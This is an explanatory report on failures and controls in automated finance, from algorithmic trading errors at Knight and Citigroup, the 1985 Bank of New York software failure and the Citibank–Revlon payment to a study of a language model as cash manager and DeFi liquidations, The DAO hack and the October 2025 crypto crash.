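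RTS 6 requires every firm to have a kill switch that it can apply to some or all of its orders and venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The draft *RTS 6* (2015) treated this knowledge as necessary for an effective switch. Knight's staff lacked it when they looked at the 33 Account.

Each year the firm must assess its own compliance. Its risk function writes a validation report, which internal auditors examine and senior management approves. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The firm must also notify the regulator in its home country and the regulators of the venues where it trades that it trades by algorithm. It does not have to register each program, but its home regulator can ask for details of its strategies and limits. Rule 15c3-5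 does not require an equivalent notification.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A large order error tested the British rules on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. A trader at Citigroup's London broker, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The tool that could have worked out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system. The form had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of the share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

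The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not see the mistake. The trader checked only one of the fields that showed the basket's value. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price, but the data feed was down and the system used minus one as the price. The trader expected to see 58 million and saw minus 58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

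A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Traders could override most of them, called soft blocks, but not the rest, called hard blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, apparently without reading them. One of these soft blocks should have shown the basket's total value, but without the data feed it displayed only a message that the figure could not be found. A second pop-up showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

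The FCA's figures allow a reader to follow the basket through the bank's systems:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248bn |
| Sent on to the algorithmic trading system | 291 | $196bn |
| Rejected on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Reached the algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended while the algorithm was selling | 242 | $163bn |
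| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately and stopped only orders worth more than $2 billion or larger than 200 million shares. The seven orders rejected on arrival failed for reasons unrelated to size, such as missing data and closed markets. The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the whole day in proportion to normal trading volume, which may have limited the damage as much as any control did. It started selling at 8:56. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen, saw the wrong position growing quickly, and after several attempts cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10.

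Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of continental European shares was just over 4% below its previous close. The FCA says only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, but there are few other explanations for a drop that lasted a few minutes on a quiet morning. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The people responsible for monitoring the algorithm did not stop it. The team that normally monitored internal trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on the 284 alerts it received about unusually large orders. Meanwhile, the desk was calling other trading desks and checking news services to find out why the market had fallen. A separate monitoring team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

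### Why the regulators fined Citigroup

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA found that the firm had failed to act with due skill and care, had failed to organise its controls responsibly, and had breached the specific duty to prevent erroneous orders.

The main gap was the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, and it would have stopped the whole London order. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved beyond a set limit. The bank had loosened that limit from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and never reviewed it. Citigroup restored the 5% limit four days after the error and added the $4 billion block within two weeks. That block would still allow a basket more than 60 times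 the intended size, so the bank also cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers April 2018 to May 2022 and describes a longer history of neglect. The PRA and Citigroup's own auditors and risk staff had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed a limit on trade value 985 times without the approval that the firm's policy required. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its algorithms one system at a time and never tested how an order would travel from one system to the next. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

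Citigroup had many more automatic controls than Knight, and they stopped or suspended most of the basket. Most of the controls that failed were set at unsuitable levels or let a trader click past them. The rules required suitable limits in general terms, as the American rule does, and the regulators showed that Citigroup's limits were unsuitable only after the market had moved.

### Supervisory reviews in 2025 and 2026

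The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade mainly with their own money and compared their latest self-assessments with RTS 6. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, and better self-assessments than the FCA found in its previous review in 2018.

Most of the weaknesses were in how firms assessed, documented, tested and oversaw their controls. Some self-assessments left out whole subjects, such as outsourced technology or the training of compliance staff. Some firms had outdated policies, tested for too few market conditions, or had not recorded who was responsible for a control. Some compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the supplier's simulation tests, and some knew little about how the algorithms had been developed.

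The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required two of the ten firms to formally attest to their progress. The findings cannot be extended to the whole market because the sample was small and did not include large banks such as Citigroup. The FCA also relied largely on the firms' own documents, though it asked for further data and held meetings.

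The Citigroup error led to a wider review of pre-trade controls in the EU, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ran in 2024 with the national market regulators it coordinates. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* describes the review as a follow-up to the 2022 crash in the Nordic countries, where the error had hit shares hardest. ESMA used the results in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026.

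In its announcement, ESMA (2026) named pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing as areas where national supervision had diverged. Firms under the same rules could therefore face different expectations in different countries. The briefing, which also has a section on AI in trading, is not binding and does not change the requirements of Article 17 and RTS 6. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's commentary, nevertheless advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

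### Why nobody had to ask who was responsible

In both the Knight and Citigroup cases, a single licensed firm had market access, ran the program and took the loss. The orders carried the firm's identifier, so exchanges could trace them. The firm could not blame a customer, since none had asked for the extra trades, and it was bound by the trades even though nobody there had wanted them.

The firms had a duty to have adequate controls, so the regulators did not have to show that anyone meant to cause harm. The SEC found that Knight's violations were "willful", but in American securities law this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The three enforcement orders penalise the firms, not the technician or the trader whose mistake started the trouble.

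This arrangement depends on the firm being able to pay. In 2012 American share trades settled after three business days, so Knight's trades of 1 August were due to settle on 6 August. By then its shares had lost about three-quarters of their value. On 5 August a group of investors agreed to put in about $400 million in return for securities convertible into Knight's shares. The firm merged with a rival, Getco, the following year. If the rescue had failed, part of the loss could have fallen on the clearing house and its other members.

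The rules also did little for other investors who had traded at distorted prices. The SEC noted that Knight's orders gave some of them worse prices than they would otherwise have received, and others better ones. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved by 30% or more. The penalties in both cases went to the government, and anyone who had sold too low or bought too high in the other stocks had to bear the loss.

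## Automated payment systems and the Bank of New York failure of 1985

Payment programs usually have less to decide than trading programs, because someone has already chosen the payee and often the amount. They can still fail on a very large scale. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York paying for government securities that it could not deliver to buyers, and the bank ended the day owing the Federal Reserve about $23.6 billion.

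### One approval for many payments

With standing orders and direct debits, the customer gives one approval for a series of payments. In batch clearing, a person approves an entire file of payments at once.

Suppose an American company pays 2,000 employees every two weeks. Its payroll software produces a file of account numbers and amounts, and a staff member releases the file to the company's bank. The bank forwards it to the automated clearing house, where software sorts the payments by receiving bank and calculates what each bank owes. The banks settle those totals through their accounts at the Federal Reserve, and the employees' banks credit the wages, usually within a day or two.

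Whoever released the file probably checked the total and the number of payments, but few of the 2,000 lines. That check can catch a total that is ten times too large, but not a correct file sent twice. On Christmas Day 2021, a scheduling fault at Santander's British bank repeated payments worth about £130 million to about 75,000 people and businesses. The duplicates came out of Santander's own money, and the bank had to ask for it back.

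### How a queue releases payments

Large-value systems such as CHAPS and Fedwire settle each payment separately and in full. A bank can send a payment only if it has enough money or credit in its account at the central bank. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) explains that banks obtain this credit by pledging collateral that they could have used elsewhere. They therefore prefer to pay with money that has just come in from other banks. If too many banks wait for each other, payments stop, which is called gridlock.

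Some systems, including CHAPS since 2013, reduce the problem with a central queue for non-urgent payments. A program searches the queue for payments that offset each other and releases them at the same time.

Suppose Banks A, B and C each hold £20 million at the central bank. A has to pay B £100 million, B has to pay C £90 million, and C has to pay A £80 million. None of them can afford its payment alone, so the program works out what would happen if all three settled together:

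| Bank | Starts with | Pays | Receives | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20m | £100m | £80m | £0 |
| B | £20m | £90m | £100m | £30m |
| C | £20m | £80m | £90m | £30m |

No balance falls below zero, so the program releases all three payments. They add up to £270 million, but only A ends with less than it had, and it is down by just £20 million. Without the program, A would have had to borrow £80 million to pay first, after which B and C could have paid in turn. If A had started with £15 million, it would have ended £5 million short, and all three payments would have stayed in the queue.

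The program controls only the timing of each payment. The banks' staff or customers still choose the payee and the amount, and a bank can withdraw a payment while it is in the queue. Once the program releases a payment, it is final.

### The Bank of New York, 21 November 1985

The Bank of New York was one of four banks that cleared most trades in US Treasury securities for the big Wall Street brokers. *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) describes how this worked. Securities arrived from the seller over Fedwire, and the Federal Reserve's system automatically took the price out of the Bank of New York's account and paid the seller. The bank then sent the securities on to the buyer, whose payment came back the same way. Until that payment arrived, the bank had an overdraft at the Fed, which was normally brief.

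On Wednesday 20 November the bank handled a record number of transfers, and its recently installed software failed when it reached 32,000 transactions. A common type of small counter can only count to 32,767, so an overflow may have caused the failure, though Ennis and Price do not discuss this. The failure damaged the database that the bank used to tell the Fed where to send each security. On Thursday, securities kept arriving and the Fed's system kept paying for them, as designed, but the bank sent out almost none and received almost no money.

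The bank's staff knew of the problem first, but their early message to the New York Fed seemed routine. They reported that they were still finishing the previous day's work and would start late. The Fed heard of a software problem at about 11:30 a.m. and learned only in the afternoon that it was preventing the bank from redelivering securities. By 2:15 p.m. the overdraft exceeded $20 billion. The bank expected to recover by early evening, but at 8:30 p.m. it was redelivering very few securities and owed nearly $30 billion.

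The Fed kept Fedwire open until 1:30 a.m. for securities and 2:15 a.m. for money so that the bank could redeliver as many securities as possible and borrow from other banks. It then lent the bank $22.6 billion, one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bank had also miscalculated its position and was overdrawn by another $1 billion, which brought the total to $23.6 billion. The bank fixed the software and repaid the Fed the next day.

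The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'* puts the interest at $5 million. The figure is plausible, since one night's interest on $22.6 billion at the Fed's 7.5% rate is about $4.7 million, and the bank paid a higher rate on the extra $1 billion. Volcker (1985), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee that the bank also had to finance some $25 billion of securities overnight without earning interest on them.

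### Why the Federal Reserve could contain it

The Fed kept the accounts through which the money moved and could lend any amount of dollars at short notice. It held the Treasury securities that had arrived for the Bank of New York, which were excellent collateral, and it knew the bank and considered it sound. Most importantly, the payments were correct. The sellers had delivered real securities at agreed prices, and buyers were waiting for them, so the bank could repay most of the loan with the buyers' money once deliveries resumed. Knight Capital had no such buyers in 2012 and had to sell its unwanted shares at whatever price it could get.

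Volcker argued that refusing to pay the sellers would have left them short of cash and pushed other banks into overdraft. By 11 a.m. on the Friday, the bank's overdraft had grown by another $2 billion, and the New York Fed stopped accepting securities for the bank's account for about an hour and a half, which gave his argument a small test. Gerald Corrigan, the New York Fed's president, later testified that some other firms then became less willing or able to transfer securities among themselves.

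Ennis and Price are less sure that the rescue was justified. They point out that everyone in this market deals under contract, so a late delivery of securities resembles a supplier's late delivery of parts to a car maker. Customers could insist on lower fees from an unreliable clearing bank, or move to another one. Customers who expect the Fed to step in have little reason to do either, and the bank then has less reason to pay for testing and back-up systems. The point about incentives is good, but the comparison with car parts is weaker, because Friday's stoppage affected transfers between other firms.

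The loan gave the bank little incentive to improve, because the 7.5% rate was below the rate at which banks were lending to each other. Volcker said that other transactions between the Fed and the bank happened to cancel out this advantage. He suggested a special penalty rate for very large loans that a bank needs because of its own computer problems. Since 2003 the Fed has charged a penalty rate on discount window loans in general.

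### Who bears the loss when a payment is wrong

At the Bank of New York, the money was late, but it went to the right people. When a thief sends the order, or the money goes to the wrong account, somebody may lose it permanently. For most transfers between American businesses and banks, the rules on who bears that loss are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted.

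A customer has to pay for an order it authorised. It may also have to pay for one it did not authorise, under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), the state's text of the main provision. The bank and the customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a telephone call to confirm each order. If a thief's order passes the procedure, the customer bears the loss as long as the procedure was "commercially reasonable" and the bank can prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and the customer's agreed instructions.

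Judges decide whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual orders, the other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. A customer that rejects a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees to be bound by the result cannot later claim that its choice was unreasonable. Until June 2026 that agreement had to be in writing, but now any record is enough.

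The customer can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own staff, systems or information. If the customer is not liable, the bank must refund the payment with interest. A customer that takes too long to report the problem loses the interest. If it still has not reported the problem a year after the bank notified it of the payment, it also loses the refund.

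Article 4A has a separate rule for mistakes. Suppose a company means to send $50,000 but types $500,000. If the bank had agreed to call about any order over $100,000 and did not call, the bank bears the extra $450,000. If there was no such agreement, or if the bank called and the company confirmed the amount, the company owes the full sum and must try to recover the excess from the payee. The same rule applies when a company's own software sends a wrong order with valid codes.

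Article 4A does not cover direct debits, because the payee starts them. Consumers get much stronger protection there:

| Who | Right to a refund |
|---|---|
| Customers in Britain | Full and immediate refund from their bank if the payee or a bank makes a mistake, with no time limit |
| Consumers in the euro area | Refund without giving a reason within eight weeks, and up to 13 months if they never authorised the debit |
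| Consumers in the United States | Refund of an unauthorised debit if they report it within 60 days of the statement |

The customer's bank generally recovers the money from the payee's bank, so the business whose program collected the wrong amount usually ends up paying. American businesses have far less time than consumers to object, often a day or so, because their banks must return disputed debits within two banking days.

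### Citibank and Revlon's lenders

Citibank, part of the same group as the London broker that sold the wrong basket of shares in 2022, made a larger mistake with cash in 2020. *In Re* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruling that settled the main dispute, describes the mistake in detail.

Citibank passed on Revlon's payments to the lenders of a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company, due in 2023. In August 2020 some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest that had built up so far. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to enter the whole loan as repaid and divert the principal (the sum owed excluding interest) to an internal account.

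Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless the user changed the default. To keep the principal in the bank, the user had to fill in three fields. A contractor's employee filled in only the one labelled "principal". A second employee of the contractor checked the entry, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that filling in one field was enough.

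Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent $893,944,008.52 of its own money as principal to 315 lender accounts. According to BTW Media, the last warning on the screen showed neither the total nor that the principal would leave the bank.

Extra approvals help most when the approvers make different mistakes. If three people each independently missed one error in a hundred, all three would miss only one in a million. At Citibank, the three approvers shared a misunderstanding, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection. Comparing the outgoing total with the sum Revlon had sent that afternoon would have exposed the mistake.

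Citibank noticed the mistake the next day and asked for its money back. Article 4A gave it no easy remedy because Citibank had issued the orders itself and the transfers were final, so it had to rely on the general law of mistaken payments. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it (Choate, 2022), but the managers for the other lenders refused to return the rest, more than $500 million.

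The lenders relied on a New York rule called discharge for value. It can let a creditor keep money it is owed, even if the payer sent it by mistake, as long as the creditor did not know about the mistake. In February 2021 the trial judge ruled for the lenders. He thought it would have been close to irrational for them to suspect one of the world's most sophisticated banks of such an error.

The appeal court overturned that decision on 8 September 2022, just over two years after the payment. It held that the rule did not apply because the loan was not yet due and because the lenders had notice of the mistake. They had grounds for suspicion, because Revlon had not given the warning of early repayment that the loan agreement required, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. All but one of the managers in the case had already authorised a lawsuit alleging that Revlon was insolvent.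 The court said that keeping the money would have given the lenders a "huge windfall" (Hill, 2022, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*).

Between the 2021 ruling and the decision on appeal, companies and lenders began adding clauses called "Revlon blockers" to their loan contracts, which require lenders to return mistaken payments.

### A language model as cash manager

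Banks employ cash managers to decide how much money to set aside for the day's payments and when to send each one. Simple rule-based programs already handle part of this work. Aldasoro and Desai tested whether a general-purpose language model could do some of the rest. Both are affiliated with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and Desai is also affiliated with the Bank of Canada. They described short situations to OpenAI's o3 model through ChatGPT, without special training, and repeated each ten times in separate sessions.

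| What the model had to deal with | Its usual choice | Runs with that choice |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, a possible urgent $10 payment next period | Delay both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period | Send the $1, hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| How much money to set aside, at a cost of 1.5%, for three periods of uncertain payments | $5 | 8 of 10 |

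Aldasoro and Desai interpret these answers as prudent cash management. The choices are mostly sensible, but some look less impressive on closer inspection.

In the first situation, the model still delayed both small payments in all ten runs when the chance of an urgent payment fell from 50% to 0.5%. Its choices began to vary only below that. Holding back the small payments delays $2 for certain, while sending them risks delaying an urgent $10. At 50%, holding back makes sense even if an urgent dollar costs no more to delay than an ordinary one. At 0.5%, it makes sense only if delaying an urgent dollar costs more than 40 times as much. The prompt didn't give these costs, so the answer isn't strictly wrong, but the model seems to have relied more on a fixed rule than on the probability of an urgent payment.

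The second choice is harder to defend. If the expected $2 does not arrive, the bank cannot cover the urgent $10 payment whether it has sent $1 or $2. If the money arrives, the bank can send the $2 payment and still have exactly $10. Sending only $1 therefore settles less with the same risk of a shortfall. The paper calls the decision not fully optimal.

In the third situation, the bank had to make a $5 payment in the first period and had a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. It had a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period. Setting aside $5 is a good answer, because that and the two receipts would cover both payments. The printed summary of the model's reasoning gives the chance of having to borrow as 0.045%, which assumes that the bank would borrow only if both receipts failed. In fact one failure is enough, so if the receipts are independent the chance is about 1.8%, roughly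 40 times higher. Setting aside $5 is still the cheapest choice at that level of risk, but a cash manager who relied on the model's estimate would have greatly underestimated the chance of having to borrow.

Aldasoro and Desai also gave an online form with multiple-choice questions to a newer version, GPT-5 in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened and completed it without help. In some questions, a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million now wanted several $50 million transfers, and the model tended to ask for human review. This is somewhat reassuring, but the form prompted the model to choose whether to process, defer, verify or flag the payments, which is easier than noticing an odd payment among thousands.

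The experiment's most important limit is that it included no other banks. A bank that delays payments protects its own balance but withholds money that other banks may be counting on. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that their model considered only its own costs, and list synchronised behaviour by similar systems as a risk. If Banks A, B and C in the earlier example had all used a model this cautious, and no program had offset their payments, each might have waited for the others all day.

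The prompts also gave the model the odds, which a real cash manager has to estimate. On 21 November 1985 the Bank of New York's normal receipts almost stopped for a reason that no payment history would have predicted. The study also did not ask human cash managers the same questions, so it cannot show whether the model did better or worse than they would have. Newer models may get the arithmetic right, but both limitations would remain.

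Aldasoro and Desai have since published the study in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures* with a more modest abstract. In the working paper they asked whether an AI agent can "perform" this kind of cash management, and in the journal version they ask whether AI models can "assist" with it. Their policy brief based on the working paper, *From prompts to payments*, also describes the agents as assistants. In the working paper they proposed putting several agents into a full simulation of a payment system, which could show whether cautious choices by each bank together cause gridlock.

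## Smart contracts: programs that hold money and run without an operator

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers each keep a copy of. The program holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. When the Bank of New York's software failed in 1985, the Federal Reserve could keep the payment system open and lend the bank what it needed. A smart contract may have nobody who can step in like this when it fails.

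### How a program takes custody

Ethereum is the blockchain best known for smart contracts. Whoever has the private key to an Ethereum account, a kind of password, controls the account. The key can belong to a person or a program, and some developers now give AI agents accounts of this kind to pay for services. A smart contract also has an address and a balance but no private key, so its ether, Ethereum's currency, can leave only when the contract's code sends it.

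Suppose a buyer puts 5 ether into a contract that pays the seller if the buyer confirms delivery and otherwise returns the money after 30 days. Neither of them can withdraw the ether before one of those conditions is met. When one of them sends the contract a message and pays a small fee, the operators of Ethereum's computers, called validators, run the code and record the result. No bank holds the ether or has to approve the payment, so a court can order the buyer to confirm delivery but cannot order a bank to freeze or release the money.

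Federal appeals judge Willett's opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) distinguishes mutable contracts, which a person or group can change, from immutable ones, which nobody can alter or remove. Developers can make a mutable contract immutable but cannot reverse that step. Many contracts are mutable because their developers keep administrator keys, which let them pause the program or replace its code.

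### A loan that nobody has to call in

Lending is one of the main uses of smart contracts. On Aave, a large lending service, lenders deposit tokens in a pool and borrowers take loans from it. The code cannot check a borrower's income or sue for repayment, so a borrower must first deposit collateral worth more than the loan.

Suppose a borrower deposits 10 ether at $4,000 each and borrows $30,000 with a liquidation threshold of 80%. The contract multiplies the value of the collateral by the threshold and divides the result by the debt to get a "health factor" of 1.07. Liquidation, the forced sale of collateral, becomes possible when the health factor drops below 1. This happens if ether falls below $3,750, a drop of only 6.25%. The contract gets the price from an oracle, a service that publishes market prices on the blockchain.

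The contract's code runs only when someone calls it, so it offers a reward for starting a liquidation. Anyone may repay some or all of the failing loan and take collateral worth slightly more than the repayment. According to DeFi Saver's *Liquidations on Aave*, most successful liquidators use their own bots, because only the fastest gets the reward. Under version 3 of Aave's rules, a liquidator may repay up to half the debt if the health factor is between 0.95 and 1 and the collateral and debt are each worth at least $2,000. Otherwise, the liquidator may repay all of it.

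If ether falls to $3,700 and the bonus is 5%, a bot can repay $15,000 and receive $15,750 of ether, or about 4.26 ether:

| | Before liquidation | After liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 10 ether, worth $37,000 | 5.74 ether, worth $21,250 |
| Debt | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| What the borrower would keep after repaying | $7,000 | $6,250 |
| Health factor | 0.99 | 1.13 |

The bot earns $750 before costs, and the borrower loses the same amount. Aave Labs acknowledges in *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine* that the older rule often liquidates more than necessary. Under version 4, a bot normally repays only enough to restore a target health factor. With a target of 1.05 and the same 5% bonus, it would repay about $9,050 instead of $15,000.

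Lenders rely on the bots to act in time. If the price of ether falls below $3,150, the 10 ether no longer cover the debt plus the bonus. At $3,000 they are worth $30,000, but a bot would repay only about $28,570 for them, which leaves the pool $1,430 short. Version 4 pays a larger bonus on weaker loans so that bots take the riskiest ones first. Morpho, a rival lender, sets a smaller bonus in markets where people can borrow more against their collateral, to prevent cascading liquidations. A larger bonus attracts bots sooner but uses up the collateral faster, so both approaches make sense.

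### How much these programs handle

Aave has processed nearly 295,000 liquidations since its launch, worth over $3.3 billion in total and about $11,000 on average, according to Aave Labs. Liquidations are only a small part of lending. The usual measure of lending as a whole is "total value locked", which sites such as DefiLlama calculate by multiplying the tokens in each contract by their market price. The total therefore rises when the price of ether does, even if nobody deposits anything. It also counts money twice if a user borrows tokens and deposits them again, so DefiLlama leaves borrowed tokens out of its standard figure for lending. Loans outstanding are a better measure of credit, and they totaled tens of billions of dollars in late 2025.

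The sites add up the value of swaps recorded on the blockchain. In late 2025, decentralised exchanges, which use smart contracts to match or price trades, handled several hundred billion dollars of immediate-delivery trades a month. Those totals include tokens that bots resold within seconds and trades that people made with themselves to earn rewards. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that trading in perpetual futures exceeds $100 billion on many days across the major venues, including those run by companies.

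### Why a falling price brings more sales

A liquidation bot usually sells the ether as soon as it receives it, because its profit disappears if the price drops by more than the bonus. The sale pushes the price down a little, which can take the next loan below its threshold.

Suppose each 1% fall in price triggers forced sales of $60 million, and it takes $100 million of sales to lower the price by 1%. Bad news that lowers the price by 1% then causes a further fall of 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If buyers withdraw and $50 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, each fall causes a larger one, and the cascade continues until buyers return or no vulnerable loans remain. The fund's selling program in the 2010 flash crash also responded to a signal that its own sales affected, but it had a fixed number of contracts to sell, whereas here the amount for sale grows as the price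 drops.

### The liquidations of 10 and 11 October 2025

At 4:50 p.m. in Washington on Friday 10 October 2025, with traditional markets closed, Donald Trump announced a new step in his trade dispute with China, according to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*. He threatened a 100% tariff. Within 24 hours crypto exchanges had liquidated positions worth $19 billion to $20 billion, the largest one-day total on record, according to CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade*. The liquidations affected about 1.6 million accounts. CoinGecko reports that exchanges liquidated $3.21 billion in a single minute, at 21:15 UTC, and $6.93 billion in the 40 minutes after the announcement. It describes the $6.93 billion as about 70% of the total, but it is about 36% of $19 billion.

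Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. A trader deposits margin, a fraction of the position's value, and the exchange tries to close the position before losses use up the margin. If the exchange cannot find a buyer in time, the losses can exceed the margin.

Suppose a trader buys futures on 10 ether at $4,000 each, with $4,000 of margin, to bet that the price will rise. If the price falls to $3,600, the margin is gone. If it jumps straight to $3,500, closing the position there loses $1,000 more than the margin. The exchange's insurance fund normally covers that loss. When the fund cannot, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders who are winning. In a simple version, the exchange picks a trader who bet on a fall by selling futures on 10 ether at $4,000 and closes that position at $3,600,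 so the trader makes $4,000 instead of $5,000. Exchanges usually start with traders who have the largest gains and the most borrowing. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes the procedure as a last resort that spreads losses among winners by a public rule, and identifies a clearing house as its closest equivalent in traditional finance.

Hyperliquid, which accounted for over $10 billion of the liquidations, runs its exchange on its own blockchain. Its rules are part of the blockchain's software, so they are not strictly a smart contract, but they work in a similar way. Binance, with about $2.4 billion, is a company that holds its customers' assets and runs private software. Bybit and OKX, which handled most of the rest, work the same way. Hyperliquid's share may look larger than it was because anyone can read its ledger, whereas Binance has stopped publishing its records of individual liquidations,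 as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) explains.

*Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) calculates that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging on 10 October, mostly within five minutes. *Slippage-at-Risk* puts the deficit at $304.5 million and the amount taken from winning traders at $704.6 million. It says this was eight times what was needed, but its own figures give about 2.3 times. Even the lower ratio suggests a crude rule, though the cost to winners depends on the price used to value their lost gains. Traders who had sold futures to protect coins they owned elsewhere lost that protection while prices were still falling.

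No one at Hyperliquid had to approve these closures. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) argues that such systems need a rule they can apply immediately, because users hold their own assets and the exchange often cannot recover money from users later. Hyperliquid's validators can still intervene. In March 2025 they removed a token called JELLY from the exchange and settled trades in it at a price that spared Hyperliquid's liquidity fund a large loss.

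Binance had staff who could compensate users. Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* summarises Binance's post-mortem, in which the company blames the tariff news, heavy borrowing and the withdrawal of market makers. Binance admitted that transfers inside its platform slowed from 21:18 to 21:51 UTC and that its price indexes for three tokens went wrong. One was USDe, a token meant to stay at one dollar that many traders used as collateral. Binance credited affected users with over $328 million.

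Star Xu, the chief executive of OKX, blamed Binance's promotion of USDe for turning an ordinary fall into a catastrophe. Binance replied that about 75% of the day's liquidations came before the index problem. The two companies compete, so neither is impartial, but CoinGecko's timeline partly supports Binance because the worst minute came before transfers slowed. The faults may still have worsened later losses, especially for traders trying to move collateral into accounts at risk of liquidation.

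Lending contracts seem to have run more smoothly that day. Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, said the service liquidated a record $180 million of collateral in an hour without human intervention. Unlike shares, crypto trades around the clock and has no automatic market-wide halt, as FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) notes. The crypto market had no general equivalent of the five-second pause that helped end the 2010 flash crash.

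### The DAO, 2016: the code worked and the result was theft

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that uses smart contracts to hold money and make decisions, usually by a vote of its token holders. The first prominent one was an investment fund called The DAO. In spring 2016 it raised about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million.

On 17 June 2016 an attacker began to drain The DAO, a smart contract that held investors' ether. Investors could withdraw their share, but the contract sent the ether before it reduced their recorded balance. The attacker wrote a second contract that started another withdrawal each time ether arrived, so The DAO kept paying out against a balance that had not changed. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether. Every payment followed the code, and an anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the ether as a legitimate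 reward for reading the code carefully.

One of The DAO's rules kept the withdrawn ether in a new contract for about four weeks, which gave others time to respond. No authority could return the money (Fortune, 2016). A group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood used similar methods to remove some of the ether before thieves could. In July, most of the people running Ethereum's computers adopted a "hard fork", a change to the blockchain's rules that is incompatible with the old version. The fork moved the fund's ether, about 12 million, to a contract from which investors could claim refunds.

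Some users refused and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the coins. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* traces the idea of Ethereum's "social layer", the people who collectively decide its rules, to this episode.

So a higher authority did exist, but using it took a month and the agreement of a majority of the network. It has been very hard to use again. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a piece of shared code, freezing about 514,000 ether in wallets that depended on it. Ethereum's users declined to change the rules a second time.

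### Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash in court

Courts have had to decide who is legally responsible for such programs, and the deciding factor has been control over the code. The company bZeroX ran contracts that let people bet on crypto prices with borrowed money. It held administrator keys and could use them to change the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to use those powers. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond the reach of the law.

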